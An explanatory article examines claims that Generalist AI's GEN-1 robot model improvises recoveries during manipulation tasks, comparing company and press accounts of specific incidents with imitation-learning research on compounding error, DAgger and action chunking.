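# GEN-1 and robots that improvise recoveries during manipulation

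## What GEN-1 is and what was reported in April 2026

GEN-1 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robots. Generalist AI, an American robotics company, released it on 2 April 2026 for manual jobs such as folding boxes, packing phones and sorting car parts into kits. The model uses data from a robot's cameras and other sensors to generate the next movements of its arms and grippers. Generalist reported that robots running GEN-1 can finish a job after something has gone wrong, such as a part slipping or a shirt landing in a heap, and that they sometimes do so with movements nobody had shown them for that job. Journalists repeated the claim over the following days and sometimes claimed more than Generalist had.

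### From fixed paths to learned policies

Most factory robots work differently. In the simplest case, an engineer gives an industrial arm a path, which is a list of joint positions, and the arm repeats it on every cycle. Sensors in the joints confirm that the arm is following the path, so the motion can be extremely precise. But nothing in this setup detects whether the part is still in the gripper, so if the part slips out, the arm completes the motion without it. Factories get around this by controlling the surroundings, with fixtures and feeders that present every part in the same position. Physical Intelligence, a rival laboratory, describes industrial robots as "programmed for repetitive motions in choreographed settings". In an essay on what it calls physical commonsense, Generalist AI likewise says that slippage, clutter and soft objects often cause failures in machines that can repeat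 a motion to the millimetre.

The alternative is a policy, a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Nobody writes out a path. The policy computes a short stretch of movement from the latest sensor readings, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with new readings. Engineers call this closed-loop control. When a washer slips, the next camera images show it at an odd angle, and the policy's output changes in response. Whether the new output is useful depends on what the policy has learned.

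Generalist's launch post for GEN-1 gives no figures for this loop, but the company has given some for GEN-1.5, the successor it released in August 2026. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the newer model takes in the last 30 seconds of video, along with other sensor readings and language, and outputs movements at 100 steps per second.

A policy gets its behaviour from data, mostly in the form of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a task being done, with the sensor readings at each moment and the movement that followed. Training compares the movement the model predicts with the one the person made, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the difference. Developers of large models usually begin with pretraining, which uses recordings of a great many activities, and follow it with fine-tuning, which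 uses data for one task. They may then add reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises the task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can take a policy beyond its demonstrations, since practice may produce movements that no demonstrator made.

The training distribution is the range of situations and motions that the training data cover. A policy tends to be less dependable outside that range, so a robot that copes with something outside it attracts attention. The term is ambiguous for a model like GEN-1, which is trained on both pretraining data and recordings of a particular task. Shaking a plastic bag may be absent from the recordings for one packing task but still resemble many motions in the pretraining data.

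### How Generalist built GEN-1

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry lead Generalist, which was founded in 2024. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Florence worked at Google DeepMind on RT-2 and PaLM-E, two early AI models for robots, and that Barry came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The article also reports that Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation two months after GEN-1 came out.

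GEN-1's predecessor, GEN-0, appeared in November 2025. Generalist had pretrained it on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, and the main result was a scaling law, a formula for how much a model improves as its training data grow. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives it as

$$L(D) = (D_c / D)^{\alpha_D}$$

where D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded movement sequences, L is the error in predicting the next movement on a given task after fine-tuning, and D_c and α_D are constants fitted to that task. If α_D were 0.1, say, doubling the pretraining data would cut the error by about 7%. Prediction error is not the same thing as getting the job done, so Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and there too more pretraining brought more successes. Size mattered as well. Models with one billion parameters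 stopped benefiting from additional data early on, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

GEN-1 continues this line of work with more data and computing power. In its launch post, Generalist AI says it pretrained the model on over half a million hours of data. The increase fits the company's earlier statement that it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Generalist AI makes the recordings by having people wear data hands, which a description quoted in the newsletter FutureParty calls "strap-on devices worn on the wrists." The devices turn the wearer's hands into pincers like a robot's and record what the person sees and does. The more common method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control. Generalist argues that delay and the poor sense of touch make remote operators slow and deliberate, and that policies trained on their recordings become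 slow too. People using the company's devices stop thinking about them after a few minutes and just react. GEN-1's pretraining data therefore contain people's reflexes, small corrections and, presumably very often, recoveries from slips, but no recoveries by robots.

Generalist's two accounts of its data do not quite match. In the GEN-0 announcement, it listed robots and wearable devices as the equipment behind its data operation. In the GEN-1 post, it says the base model used no robot data for either GEN-0 or GEN-1. Both can be true if the robots supplied only the fine-tuning data, but Generalist does not say whether they did.

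Many other robot models are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a model already trained on internet text and images and adding the ability to output movements. Other developers build on world models, which predict how a scene will change. Generalist started from neither, though it says it has borrowed ideas from both. In a follow-up post, Generalist AI (2026) reports that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch, and calls vision-language training a crutch for a field that was short of physical data. If this account is right, what GEN-1 has learned about bags, washers and shirts comes mostly from recordings of people handling things and hardly at all from written descriptions of them.

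For each result that Generalist AI reports, adapting the model to the task took about one hour of robot data. Since the pretrained model has never controlled a robot, that hour has to fit it to both a new body and a new task. GEN-0's best models used more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Generalist also lists reinforcement learning and "multimodal human guidance" among its methods, but it doesn't explain the guidance or say whether practice time counts towards the hour. Readers would need both details to know what a robot had already encountered before a given recovery.

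Generalist also says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model, because it includes techniques that run at inference time, while the robot is operating, as well as trained parameters. One of these techniques, harmonic reasoning, goes back to GEN-0, which the company trained to "think" and act simultaneously instead of stopping to plan. Chatbots are similar in that their performance also depends on the software around the model. A recovery seen on video therefore comes from the whole system, and viewers can't tell from the video alone how much of it came from pretraining.

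### Mastery and the place of improvisation in it

The post's full title is *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery*. An embodied foundation model is a large model trained on broad physical interaction data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. Generalist uses "mastery" to mean reliability, speed and improvisation together.

Reliability is the ability to do a task repeatedly without help. The company shows long unattended runs and success rates of about 99% on several tasks, but concedes that other tasks fall short. Speed is how quickly the robot finishes a task, regardless of motor speed. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for GEN-0 and for π0, a model from Physical Intelligence. It can also work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. This is harder than playing a recording back at double speed, because objects slide and swing differently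 when a robot moves them quickly, and the policy has to react to those differences.

Generalist uses "improvisation" to mean finding a solution in an unexpected situation where predefined behaviour would not be enough. The company believes this is the most critical ability robotics has lacked. It argues that industrial robots have been fast and reliable since the early 1960s, but only because engineers kept unexpected situations away from them. Kitchens and busy packing stations are not controlled in this way. The post borrows from the psychologist William James the idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means, which an arm on a fixed path cannot do.

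Generalist also says that improvisation contributes to reliability and speed, which seems right. A robot that can pick up a dropped part does not have to stop and wait for a person, so recoveries raise the success rate. The company acknowledges that recoveries are harder to measure, and it gives examples of improvisation rather than figures like the percentages and seconds it reports for reliability and speed.

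### The April claims and who made them

Three claims about GEN-1 circulated in April 2026. The first was that it compensates for disruptions, such as a slip or a snag, that take a task off its expected course. The second was that it makes motions it was not explicitly taught, and the third was that it connects ideas to solve new problems.

Generalist itself made the claim about disruptions in a post on 2 April, where it described "emergent behaviors to recover in unexpected scenarios". Emergent here means that the behaviour appeared after training, though no one had trained for it specifically. Generalist's main example was a robot that regrasps a bumped washer in any of several ways, and it called such behaviours "well outside the training distribution". It also cautioned that emergent behaviour can be a liability.

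Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026) reported the best-known case the same day. A robot was stuffing toy plants into plastic bags when a toy snagged, and it shook the bag until the toy slid down, which the magazine called "something it had not been programmed to do." That description is weaker than it sounds, because nobody programs particular movements into a learned policy, so it would fit the robot's most routine motions as well. Generalist's statement about the training distribution is much stronger because it concerns what the data contained.

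In the trade press, The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), published on 3 April, stayed close to the launch post and attributed nearly every claim to the company. SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026), published on 6 April, ranked recovery from interruptions as the most important result, above reliability and speed. It dates the release to a Friday, although 2 April was a Thursday. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) likewise emphasized improvisation, presenting it as what factory arms lack.

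The general press makes the claim about untaught motions most directly. Hofer (2026) wrote *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* on 7 April for the magazine of a European online retailer. The version on the sister site Digitec introduces GEN-1 as a model that "independently compensates for disruptions" and masters movement sequences "it has not explicitly learnt". Hofer also quotes Felix Yanwei Wang, a researcher at Generalist, from a company video: "Nobody has programmed the robot to learn from mistakes - and yet it does." Wang adds that the robot does this "for free". The English is machine-translated from Hofer's article, so these are probably not Wang's exact words. "For free" sounds authentic, because the company's essay on physical commonsense uses the same expression for corrections that need no extra training. "Learn from mistakes" is more doubtful. Generalist's launch post describes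 robots that recover from mistakes while working, and it lists learning from experience among the methods that improve performance on a task. But a robot can recover from a slip without learning from it, and the post reports no robot that handled a second slip better because of the first.

The claim that GEN-1 connects ideas to solve new problems has the weakest basis in what the company wrote. Generalist did not use that phrase in its launch post, which described robots that creatively improvise solutions and "combining knowledge that is grounded in real physics" with an understanding of space, time and consequences. Florence came closer when he told Forbes that robotics is now at a moment like the one when people asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a completely new limerick. A new limerick recombines familiar words and a familiar form, and the comparison suggests that GEN-1 does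 something similar with movements. SiliconANGLE went further and wrote that the model "thinks outside the box".

Generalist AI's later descriptions of GEN-1 vary with the occasion. In its June funding announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, the company credited GEN-1 with a "capacity for creative problem solving". In its technical post on GEN-1.5 two months later, it wrote that GEN-1 had shown "initial signs" of improvisational intelligence, and that it had first observed "traces" of the behaviour in GEN-1.

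## The reported recoveries, case by case

Generalist, its investors and the press describe about a dozen incidents in which a robot did something its trainers had not expected. Most are described in a sentence or less. Only two, involving a toy stuck in a bag and a washer knocked askew, are described in enough detail to follow step by step.

### The bag

Forbes described a pair of robot arms opening plastic bags on a conveyor belt and stuffing a plush potted plant into each one. When one toy snagged halfway in, the robot paused, raised its other arm, gripped the other side of the bag, shook it until the toy slid to the bottom, and put the bag back on the belt. According to the magazine, the robot was not supposed to pick up the bag.

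An arm following a fixed routine would have let go of the toy at the usual point and moved on, leaving a half-filled bag for someone further down the line. Putting the bag back mattered as much as shaking it, because the bag ended up where a properly filled one would have been and the work could continue.

Forbes wrote that the robot paused "as if assessing its work", which is an interpretation of the pause it observed. A learned policy can pause for more mundane reasons, for instance because the people who recorded the demonstrations tended to hesitate at the same point. The magazine's description does not date the incident or name the model that was running. Readers could easily assume it was GEN-1, because the article introduces GEN-1 a few lines later.

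In its launch post, Generalist AI lists "shaking a bag to seat an object" among the behaviours it credits to large-scale pretraining. The post and the article came out on the same day and their descriptions fit, so they probably refer to the same robot, or at least the same task. But the company does not tie the example specifically to GEN-1 either.

A third version, easily confused with these, comes from Andrew Barry, now Generalist's chief technology officer, in Automated's podcast episode *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), recorded in April and released on 10 June. Barry's team had taught a robot to pick up a baggie with its left hand and shake it. On one run the robot used its right hand instead and finished the task. The team did not believe it. Andy Zeng, another cofounder, was convinced that somebody must have used the right hand in the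 data for that task. While ill with flu the following week, he watched every minute of it and found that nobody had.

This must be a different incident. In Barry's story, the robot had been taught the shake and the surprise was which hand it used, whereas in Forbes the surprise was that the robot lifted and shook the bag. Barry also mentions no snag, so the robot was not recovering from anything. Barry places the event "very early on", with one of the first models that had a pretrained base, which puts it well before GEN-1.

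There may have been a third incident. In boldstart's *GeneralistAI*, a post marking the launch of GEN-1, one of the company's early investors recalls a robot that was doing a task with its right hand and switched to its left when something in the setup changed. The order of the hands is the reverse of that in Barry's story, and the investor does not mention a bag. A separate event seems more likely, because the investor describes watching it in person and remembers a change in the setup, which Barry does not. But it could be the same event with the hands misremembered.

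Barry's story also makes the Forbes case a little less surprising. Generalist's staff had demonstrated bag-shaking to a robot at least once, long before the article appeared. If the training data for the plush toys included recordings like those, the robot was using a shake it had already learned in a new situation, which would still be useful but is a smaller achievement than inventing the shake. Of these accounts, only the baggie story includes a search of the data, and that search covered only the recordings for that one task.

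### The washer

The washer example comes from the task of sorting car parts into kits. Normally, Barry says, one hand picks up the washer and puts it on a shelf, then the other hand takes it from the shelf and pushes it into a slot. In this case, a knock leaves the washer crooked in the gripper.

Generalist AI's launch post lists three responses. The robot may set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into the slot so that the slot holds it while the fingers take a better grip, or use the other hand to turn it while the first hand keeps hold. The company calls bracing the washer in the slot extrinsic dexterity, which means using something outside the hand, such as an edge or a tabletop, to shift an object within the grasp. A two-fingered gripper needs this help because it mostly can't roll a washer between its fingers the way a person can.

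An arm on a fixed path would have carried the crooked washer to the slot and jammed it against the edge.

Barry saw the two-handed version happen while he was filming. He told Automated that the team wanted good footage and was hitting the robot with a hockey stick. The washer ended up badly placed in one hand, and the robot reoriented it in mid-air with the other hand and put it in the slot. Barry says this movement is not in the data, but adds, "I can't prove it to you". By then the company had far more recordings than Zeng or anyone else could watch.

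RoboHorizon writes that the robot "accidentally bumps" the washer and then "assesses the situation". Neither detail comes from Generalist's post, which does not explain how the washer gets bumped. In the scene Barry filmed, people bumped it on purpose. Generalist adds its own interpretation when it writes that the robot can "even decide" to use its other hand, since viewers can see only the other hand arriving in a video.

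The company does not report how often the robot chose each response, or how often none of them worked. It also does not say whether the robot used the three responses in the same situation or in three different ones. For example, the robot may need to use the table when a washer hangs by its rim, and its other hand when the washer is turned sideways. Matching a different response to each position is useful, but a policy that can solve the same problem in several ways comes closer to William James's idea of intelligence.

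Generalist reports in *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* that it also used a hockey stick at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, where a robot running GEN-0 packed boxes for visitors. The company wanted to show the model's resilience but does not describe any particular recovery. FindTube's video *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, from about a month after GEN-1's release, includes a task with flexible belts. One speaker calls the belts very hard to model and says they would not know how to program the task by hand. The speaker says that after training, you can hit the work with a hockey stick halfway through and "the robot just fixes it", but does not explain how. The same video shows GEN-1 servicing a robot vacuum, and the staff ask what happens when someone knocks a pad out of the robot's hands but do not describe the outcome.

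These are staged disruptions. A blow from a stick is a fair test of whether a robot can cope with a sudden change, and staff can repeat it at will, but it doesn't represent what goes wrong in an ordinary shift, such as parts arriving bent or sticking together.

### Shirts, misplaced items and falling objects

GEN-1's laundry task is folding T-shirts, and Generalist AI shows a run of 86 in a row without human help. The disruption is a shirt that ends up in an unusual position. Generalist AI describes the recovery in one sentence, saying only that the model works out how to recover when "large deformable objects" are in "very unexpected configurations".

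The Robot Report gave T-shirts as an example of the deformable objects. Digitec described a video in which robotic hands refold a displaced shirt, so there is footage of at least one such recovery. SiliconANGLE illustrated the problem with what "a classic example could be": fabric curls, wrinkles and sometimes flips inside out, and the robot straightens it out without making things worse. Nobody has reported seeing GEN-1 turn a shirt the right way out.

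A fixed routine would close its grippers where the corners of a flat shirt should be and fold whatever it caught. GEN-1 did something different, but it is hard to judge what, because no one describes how the shirt lay, which movements the robot made or how many attempts it took. Cloth rarely lands the same way twice, so any set of folding demonstrations must include a lot of straightening and smoothing. Recovering a displaced shirt may only require the same straightening and smoothing from a worse starting position.

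Even less is known about the two remaining examples in Generalist's post, "reorganizing misplaced items" and "reaching for falling objects", and the company doesn't name a task for either. A robot following a fixed routine would not respond to a misplaced or falling item.

Moving the misplaced items was a recovery only if they were in the way. Otherwise, the robot was tidying up without being asked, which is a side effect. That is a real possibility, because Generalist AI later reported that versions of GEN-1.5 trained only to put a single block into a bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour.

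Generalist describes the robot reaching for a falling object but does not report whether it ever caught one. Something dropped from 20 centimetres above a table lands in about a fifth of a second, which leaves an arm very little time. A reach that comes too late to save the object is still interesting, and presumably common in recordings of people at work, who grab at things they drop.

### Earlier cases from GEN-0

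Similar behaviour appeared before GEN-1. Generalist's essay on physical commonsense, *The Dark Matter of Robotics*, came out before the GTC demonstration and presents four video clips of robots running versions of GEN-0 adapted to particular tasks.

In the first clip, a robot is fitting a washer into a tight foam slot when the washer slips. The robot catches it and nudges it twice to get it in. A fixed routine would have pushed once, with the washer out of place. In the second, a robot is packing a box with a cardboard tray that has to fold inwards. It folds the tray with its other finger, which the company labels a recovery, and then tucks the edge of the flap into the box. Presumably the first finger had missed, in which case a fixed routine would have pushed the flap against an unfolded tray.

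In the third clip, a Tic Tac container lies against the wall of a bin, leaving no room for a finger on that side. The robot nudges the container away from the wall and picks it up. An arm following a fixed path would probably have driven a finger into the plastic. The container was against the wall from the start, so the nudge prevents a failure rather than repairing one. In the last clip, a robot flips a box of accessories, immediately grasps it and pats it down into a lid. The company mentions no mishap in this clip.

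Generalist says only that the robots in these clips do "just a little more" than one would expect from their task-specific data, a much weaker claim than the one it makes for GEN-1. Some of that difference may reflect real progress. But GEN-0 catching a slipping washer looks fairly similar to GEN-1 regrasping a bumped one, and the company has not shown the two models responding to the same disruption.

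The dates don't quite fit either. Generalist AI said in August 2026 that it first saw traces of improvisation in GEN-1. That is hard to reconcile with the GEN-0 clips, and harder still with the right-handed baggie, which Barry remembers as the first big surprise for the whole company. Perhaps the August post uses "improvisation" in a stricter sense.

### Three grades of recovery

The behaviours called "improvisation" in these accounts vary a good deal in how far they depart from the task's own data, so they are easier to compare when sorted into three grades.

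A retry repeats the motion that has just failed. Barry says that people often miss their grip and succeed by trying again, and that Generalist's robots do this too. The robot has to respond to the failure, but it needs no new movement. On video, a robot could also appear to recover from a miss that it had learned from its demonstrations. Barry told Automated about robots that had learned to miss an object every time before picking it up, because the demonstrator had missed and regrasped in the recordings.

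In a switch, the robot changes to another motion from the task's data at a point where the demonstrations would not normally include it. Setting the bumped washer down and picking it up again is probably a switch, because the normal sequence already includes putting the washer on a shelf and taking it off.

A recovery is graded as a new strategy if the task's data contain no example of it, and only this grade is improvisation in the strict sense. The table grades each case on the account of the people who reported it.

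| What the robot did | Model | Grade | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudged a washer a second time | GEN-0 | Retry | The clip itself |
| Refolded a displaced shirt | GEN-1 | Retry or switch | Movements that nobody describes |
| Set a washer down and regrasped it | GEN-1 | Switch | Barry's description of the normal sequence |
| Folded a tray with the other finger | GEN-0 | Switch or new strategy | Whether demonstrators ever used that finger |
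| Moved a container away from a wall | GEN-0 | Switch or new strategy | Whether demonstrators met containers in that position |
| Braced a washer in the slot | GEN-1 | New strategy | Generalist's word about its data |
| Turned a washer with the other hand | GEN-1 | New strategy | Barry's word, which he says he cannot prove |
| Lifted and shook a bag | Not stated | New strategy | Forbes' statement that lifting the bag was not part of the job |

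Generalist describes all three washer responses as far outside the training distribution. Turning the part in mid-air with two hands seems further outside it than setting the part down, which is an ordinary step in this job.

The baggie case does not fit the table because nothing had gone wrong. It is also hard to grade because the data included picking up and shaking, but not with the right hand. Changes of hand are the most common surprise in these accounts, appearing in the baggie story, the investor's recollection and the washer case. They also appear with GEN-1.5, which brushed a block into a bowl with either hand after demonstrations with only one, and used its free hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips. Recordings of people include many movements done with either hand, so swapping hands may be one of the easier departures from demonstrated behavior for a model pretrained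 on them. It may also be a smaller departure than sweeping with a banana or scooping with a dustpan, as GEN-1.5 did in other trials.

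## How a robot trained on demonstrations recovers from a disruption

Robots that learn by copying demonstrations tend to do badly once something has gone wrong. Researchers have studied the reasons since at least 2010, and their work helps show where a recovery like GEN-1's could come from.

### Why small errors grow

In imitation learning, a policy copies demonstrations, so it learns about the situations the demonstrators encountered. Competent demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so recordings of a kitting job might contain thousands of washers held squarely in the gripper and only a few held at an angle.

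While the robot works, its movements determine what its cameras see next. Suppose the gripper closes two millimetres off centre. The washer tilts slightly, and the next image differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong. A wrong movement makes the following image differ even more from the recordings. Engineers call this compounding error. According to Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), it explains a common pattern in robotics, where it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half of the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

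A disruption, such as a blow from a hockey stick, can put the robot in a situation that the demonstrations never showed, without gradual drift first. Errors then compound as before, because the robot has to guess how to move from unfamiliar images, and a bad guess makes the next images even less familiar. Most of the theory deals with small deviations, though, not large ones such as a washer turned sideways.

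### Two bounds on the cost of a mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how bad compounding error can get. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in situations from the demonstrations. If J is the expected total cost of doing the task, then

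$$J(\text{robot}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy never recovers, so every step after the mistake also goes wrong.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a robot whose mistakes stayed isolated would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average. The bound allows 0.001 × 100², or 10, extra mistakes, a hundred times as many. The actual number can reach about half the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program learns to produce each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to run on its own output. With the same T and ε, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 mistakes.

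Their paper also introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot attempts the task with its current policy. An expert then goes through the situations the robot got into and gives the right action for each one. The developers add these answers to the training data, train the policy again and repeat the process, so the data come to cover the robot's own mistakes. The bound becomes

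$$J(\text{robot}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + u\,\varepsilon T + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not grow with the length of the task. The new quantity, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 5, the middle term is 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5, a twentieth of the earlier figure. With u = 100, where one mistake can ruin the whole task, the term is 10 again and the remedy guarantees no improvement.

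The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε has a different meaning in the second formula, where it is the error rate in situations the robot itself got into. Those situations are probably more varied and harder to learn, so a rate of 0.001 may take much more work to reach. Also, u depends on the job as well as the method. A robot may lose only a few seconds if it drops a washer onto the table, but if the washer rolls under the bench, it may fail the whole task, however good its policy is.

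The formulas show that a policy needs examples of good movements in bad situations to recover, but they don't predict a real robot's failure rate. GEN-1.5 takes 100 steps per second, so after ten seconds, with ε still at 0.001, the first bound reaches 1,000. That is also the highest cost that 1,000 steps can have, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome.

### Continuous movements and action chunks

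Both bounds count each action as either right or wrong. That suits a board game, but a robot arm never moves exactly as the demonstrator did, so every action would count as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far the robot strays, and its results are worse than either bound. It constructs tasks in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself.

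The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's strategy keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell the two systems apart, so whichever strategy the policy learns will make small errors grow rapidly in one of them. A robot that did nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not be imitating either demonstrator.

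The proof of this worst case covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current situation alone, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Other policies can avoid it, and so can simple imitation if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. If the system is unstable, ordinary demonstrations are not enough, whatever the learning method.

One standard way around this problem is action chunking, in which a policy predicts a short run of movements and the robot carries out some of them before the policy processes new images. Chunking raises success rates, even though it should make recovery harder because the robot can't respond to new images during the run. Researchers disagree about why it helps.

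In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why executing actions in chunks helps. If the system is stable, a deviation shrinks while the robot follows the chunk, before the policy can react to it wrongly. They proved that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task. In practice, stability usually means that a low-level controller is steering the gripper to a requested position. For systems that aren't stable, they recommend adding random noise that pushes the demonstrators' movements off course, while recording the movements they intended, so that the data include how an expert corrects the deviations.

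In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested delayed policies, which choose a new movement at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that used the latest image for each movement succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so its advantage cannot come from deciding less often. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that older images help because less error has built up in them. Chunked policies did better than delayed ones on some other tasks, including one that involves hanging a tool, where they succeeded 75.2% of the time against 51.6%. The researchers attribute this to how a chunked policy learns to predict each movement from many different moments,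 which makes it act like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel out.

Delay protects against the policy's own gradual drift, which is the problem Lazzati and colleagues studied, but it slows the response to anything sudden. If the robot has just been knocked, an image from before the knock shows the washer where it used to be.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid this trade-off. They argue that chunks mostly make up for short memory. People remember what they were doing a moment ago, but many policies receive only the last one or two images. For example, a demonstrator may pause before inserting a part. Two images don't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy trained on that demonstration may hover over the part indefinitely. A long chunk prevents this because it includes the movement that follows the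 pause.

When Zeng and colleagues gave policies a longer memory, the most reactive ones did best or nearly best. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, extending the memory from two images to eight cut the best interval between looks from eight steps to two and raised success rates. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history usually perform very poorly. The amount of data may explain why the two groups' results differ. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulated tasks, long-memory policies that looked often still lagged with 200 demonstrations but led with 1,000. Generalist has far more data than either group, and GEN-1.5 takes in 30 seconds of video, so its models may well be able to react quickly without losing track of where they are in the task.

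A robot can react quickly to a disruption and still fail to correct it. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into a policy's movements and measured whether they grew or shrank. The errors did not reliably shrink, whether the robot played out the rest of its action chunk or the policy looked again and replanned. Goyal recommends training policies on deviations they must recover from, because standard imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

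### Where a recovery can come from

Most recoveries require frequent sensing and correction, because a robot cannot respond to a slip it hasn't detected. A policy that observes the scene only twice a second will usually detect a dropped part after it has landed on the table. The robot also needs a way to choose what to do once it detects a problem.

The robot may learn what to do from human slips in its training data. People often fumble, catch things and adjust their grip, and recordings of them include both the problem and the recovery. This resembles the deliberate noise that Zhang and colleagues recommend, but their recordings keep only the intended movement. An ordinary recording also includes the slip, which a policy may copy along with the recovery. Barry's robots learned in this way to miss an object every time before picking it up.

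Developers can also demonstrate recoveries. Someone drops the part or closes the lid on purpose, and an operator shows the robot how to carry on. These demonstrations directly cover the mishaps that developers anticipate, and perhaps others that look similar.

A robot may also learn to recover through reinforcement learning, by stumbling on a way out of trouble during its own attempts. People can speed this up by taking over when the robot goes wrong, as in DAgger. Zeng and colleagues tried this in simulation, with three rounds of 40 corrections each. The corrections mainly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. They did not stop policies with short memories from repeatedly lining up a part without inserting it, because the corrections came from the same kind of demonstrator as the original data, whose next move depended on things the policy could not see.

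Finally, inference-time techniques change how a trained policy runs. Physical Intelligence's real-time action chunking, for example, keeps a robot fast and precise even when a large model takes a while to compute its next movements. Such methods are unlikely to teach a robot a new way to hold a washer, but they can determine whether it responds in time using what it has learned. Zeng and colleagues found that choosing the best number of steps between observations can raise a success rate by tens of percentage points without retraining.

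### What Generalist reports, and its argument for wearable devices

GEN-1 draws on most of these sources. Generalist AI reports using real-time control, recordings of people, reinforcement learning and inference-time techniques. It also reports using "multimodal human guidance", which it does not explain but which could include corrections during operation. The launch post does not mention deliberate demonstrations of recovery, and the phrase "recovery behaviors not explicitly trained for" suggests that there were none for the behaviours the post describes.

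In the post, Generalist does not say how much each of these ingredients contributes to the recoveries. It attributes improvisation to large-scale pretraining in one passage, and elsewhere says that the other methods all improve performance on a given task. To separate their effects, Generalist would have to remove one ingredient at a time and knock the washer again. The closest evidence in the post is a comparison of average success rates, which were 19% for models without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. The gap between the models without pretraining and GEN-0 shows that pretraining matters a great deal. But these rates measure finished tasks rather than recoveries, and the gap between GEN-0 and GEN-1 combines the effect of more data with that of everything else that changed between the two models.

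Generalist explains these recoveries more broadly by what it calls physical commonsense, an intuition for forces, friction and uncertainty that lets people adjust a movement partway through. It traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 about knowledge that people have but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. It also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that it is harder to give machines a toddler's physical skills than to make them calculate.

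Generalist argues by analogy with language models, which acquired a kind of commonsense about words from very large amounts of text. A robot model might similarly acquire physical commonsense from very large amounts of physical interaction. Generalist considers text and pictures from the internet insufficient because they lack the loop in which a person acts, feels the result and adjusts. For example, a child pouring water feels the jug get lighter and the grip become slippery, sensations that a description of pouring does not provide.

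The delay and poor sense of touch in remote operation are supposed to weaken the same feedback loop, because the operator sees a slip on the screen too late to react by reflex. Generalist's handheld devices let the wearer feel the object's resistance directly, and people have used them to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. If a potato starts to slip, the wearer's hand tightens before they think about it, and the device records the movement. Generalist argues that a model trained on enough of these reactions could fill in what is missing from the recordings for a particular task.

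This fits the theory fairly well. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that a policy benefits from seeing an expert recover from many small deviations, and people working quickly with their hands presumably produce more of those than a careful remote operator does. The fit is imperfect because DAgger works by covering the situations that the robot itself gets into, while GEN-1's pretraining data contain only those that people get into. A robot arm may slip in ways a human wrist doesn't, for example because its controller lags or it squeezes too hard. The hour of robot data and the reinforcement learning would have to cover these slips.

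Physical commonsense may also be just another name for the behaviour it is meant to explain. Testing it would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same number of hours, one on wearable recordings and one on data from remote operation, and then disturbing both. Generalist reports no such test. Other developers have used data from remote operation to train robots that recover well, so wearable recordings are not essential, although they may be cheaper or produce a wider range of recoveries.

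### Atlas and the dropped parts

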